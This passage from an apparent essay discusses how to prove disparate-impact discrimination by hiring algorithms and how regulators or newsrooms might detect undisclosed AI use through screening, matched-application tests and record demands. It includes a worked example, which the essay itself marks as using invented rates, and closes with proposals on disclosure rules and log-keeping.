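Many legal scholars think AI makes discrimination harder to prove. Kim and Eisler argue the opposite. They focus on disparate impact, the doctrine in US law that can make an unjustified practice illegal if it disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intention. In their view, algorithms suit it better than people do for three reasons:

- An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager's judgement varies with mood and fatigue.
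- Testers can run it again with altered inputs and measure the difference.
- It is a single process, so plaintiffs can point to it as the specific practice that the law requires them to identify. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Walmart whose plaintiffs had challenged thousands of managers' separate decisions.

They conclude that lawsuits are rare because potential plaintiffs lack information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm processed their application, and those who do see only their own result.

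The claim about consistency needs qualifying. Talenteria gave identical CVs scores that differed by up to 1.73 points. Kim and Eisler argue that a language model's answers vary around a stable pattern, which a large enough test will reveal. That is true of one version of a model, but Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so a test that runs from January to June may average over six systems.

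Kim and Eisler's argument also starts with an algorithm already known to be in use. Rerunning an algorithm helps only people who know it is there and can access it. They propose three reforms to supply the missing information. Courts would let testers with synthetic profiles sue, extending a 1982 Supreme Court decision that allowed a housing tester to sue although she never meant to rent. Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would report outcomes by race and sex. Regulators would have the right to audit aggregate results without seeing source code.

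The reporting proposal has the same weakness as Local Law 144 if it applies only to organisations that use algorithms, because an organisation that denies using them would report nothing. Requiring outcomes from every large employer would avoid this and also expose discrimination by people. Federal enforcement looks unlikely for now, which leaves private lawsuits and state laws. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published an opinion that Kim and Eisler read as a sign that the administration will stop pursuing disparate impact claims.

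### Screening, testing and compelling records

Some methods take far more resources than others, so it makes sense to use the less demanding ones widely and the more demanding ones on whatever they turn up. Bollinger and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems that escape human control. They suggest using open sources to find anomalies and build a case for access to closed records, but not as a substitute for those records. They also recommend searching procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. A contract can show that an office bought a scoring tool, but not which claims the tool scored.

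Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 employers that have disclosed nothing. Unknown to the regulator, 100 of them screen applicants with an AI system, 200 use fixed rules and 700 rely on people. The regulator first looks at contracts, decision times and the wording of rejections. This flags 80% of the AI users, 80% of the fixed-rule users and 5% of the employers that rely on people. It then sends the flagged employers matched applications designed to tell a language model from a rule. Of the employers tested, this second step flags 60% of the AI users, 10% of the fixed-rule users and 5% of those that rely on people.

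| Employers remaining | AI system | Fixed rules | People | Share that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 200 | 700 | 10% |
| After screening | 80 | 160 | 35 | 29% |
| After active tests | 48 | 16 | 2 | 73% |

These rates are invented, because nobody has measured how well matched applications detect AI, and they are probably generous. Even so, more than a quarter of the employers left at the end are not hiding AI use, and the regulator has missed 52 of the 100 that are.

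The active tests also take a lot of work. Sending 200 matched pairs to each of 275 employers requires 110,000 applications, more than Kline and colleagues sent to their 108 companies. A regulator with subpoena power might do better to skip this stage and demand records from all 275 employers, which would identify 80 AI users instead of 48. Active tests are more useful to newsrooms and research groups, which can't compel employers to hand over records, or to a regulator that must show a judge good grounds before it can do so.

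A regulator could also demand records from a small random sample of employers that it did not suspect. In the example, 100 random demands among the 934 employers that dropped out of the screening would uncover five or six AI users. The regulator could then estimate how many AI users the screening misses, and it would have the ground truth that outsiders lack. Random demands would also help make concealment risky for an employer that had learned to avoid detection by delaying its rejections and rewording its letters.

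#### Accusing the wrong organisation

The response should match the strength of the evidence. A request for records takes up some of an innocent employer's staff time, so a 29% chance of finding something may justify it. A newspaper headline naming the employer can do lasting damage, and a 73% chance is too low to justify one. A newsroom that gets no further than testing can still publish a finding about the whole group, such as an estimate that at least 40 of the employers it examined probably use undisclosed AI. It can also put its evidence to each employer and report the reply, as *Null Compliance* did when it invited employers to correct errors.

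Publishing a detection method in detail makes it easier to check but also easier to evade. ICML's planted phrases caught only careless reviewers, partly because the trick was public. A regulator can keep a test's details confidential and have an independent expert review them, but a newsroom that won't explain how it reached an accusation will struggle to defend it.

#### Making honesty cheaper than hiding

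Employers compare the cost of disclosing AI use with the cost of not disclosing it. *Null Compliance* calculates that violating Local Law 144 for a year could in theory cost at most $547,500, while a published audit could lead to a much larger discrimination claim. There was hardly any enforcement, so the expected fine was far lower. For example, if an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of being caught, even the maximum fine amounts to an expected cost of about $11,000.

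Making detection more likely helps reduce undisclosed AI use, and so does making disclosure less of a disadvantage. If a rule required every employer to state whether it used AI in hiring, silence would no longer be ambiguous. An employer hiding a tool would have to make a false statement, which a single document could disprove. The rule would need to define AI use broadly, so that an employer could not truthfully answer "no" because its tool counted for only 40% of the decision.

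Organisations must also keep records before anyone can demand them. The UK's Ministry of Defence, for example, keeps no central log of AI use in its policy documents. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to keep high-risk systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months. If the office handling Nadia's claim kept only those logs, an investigator could see that the model had marked the claim for refusal at 4:52 p.m., but not whether an officer had considered it before the email went out at 2:14 a.m.
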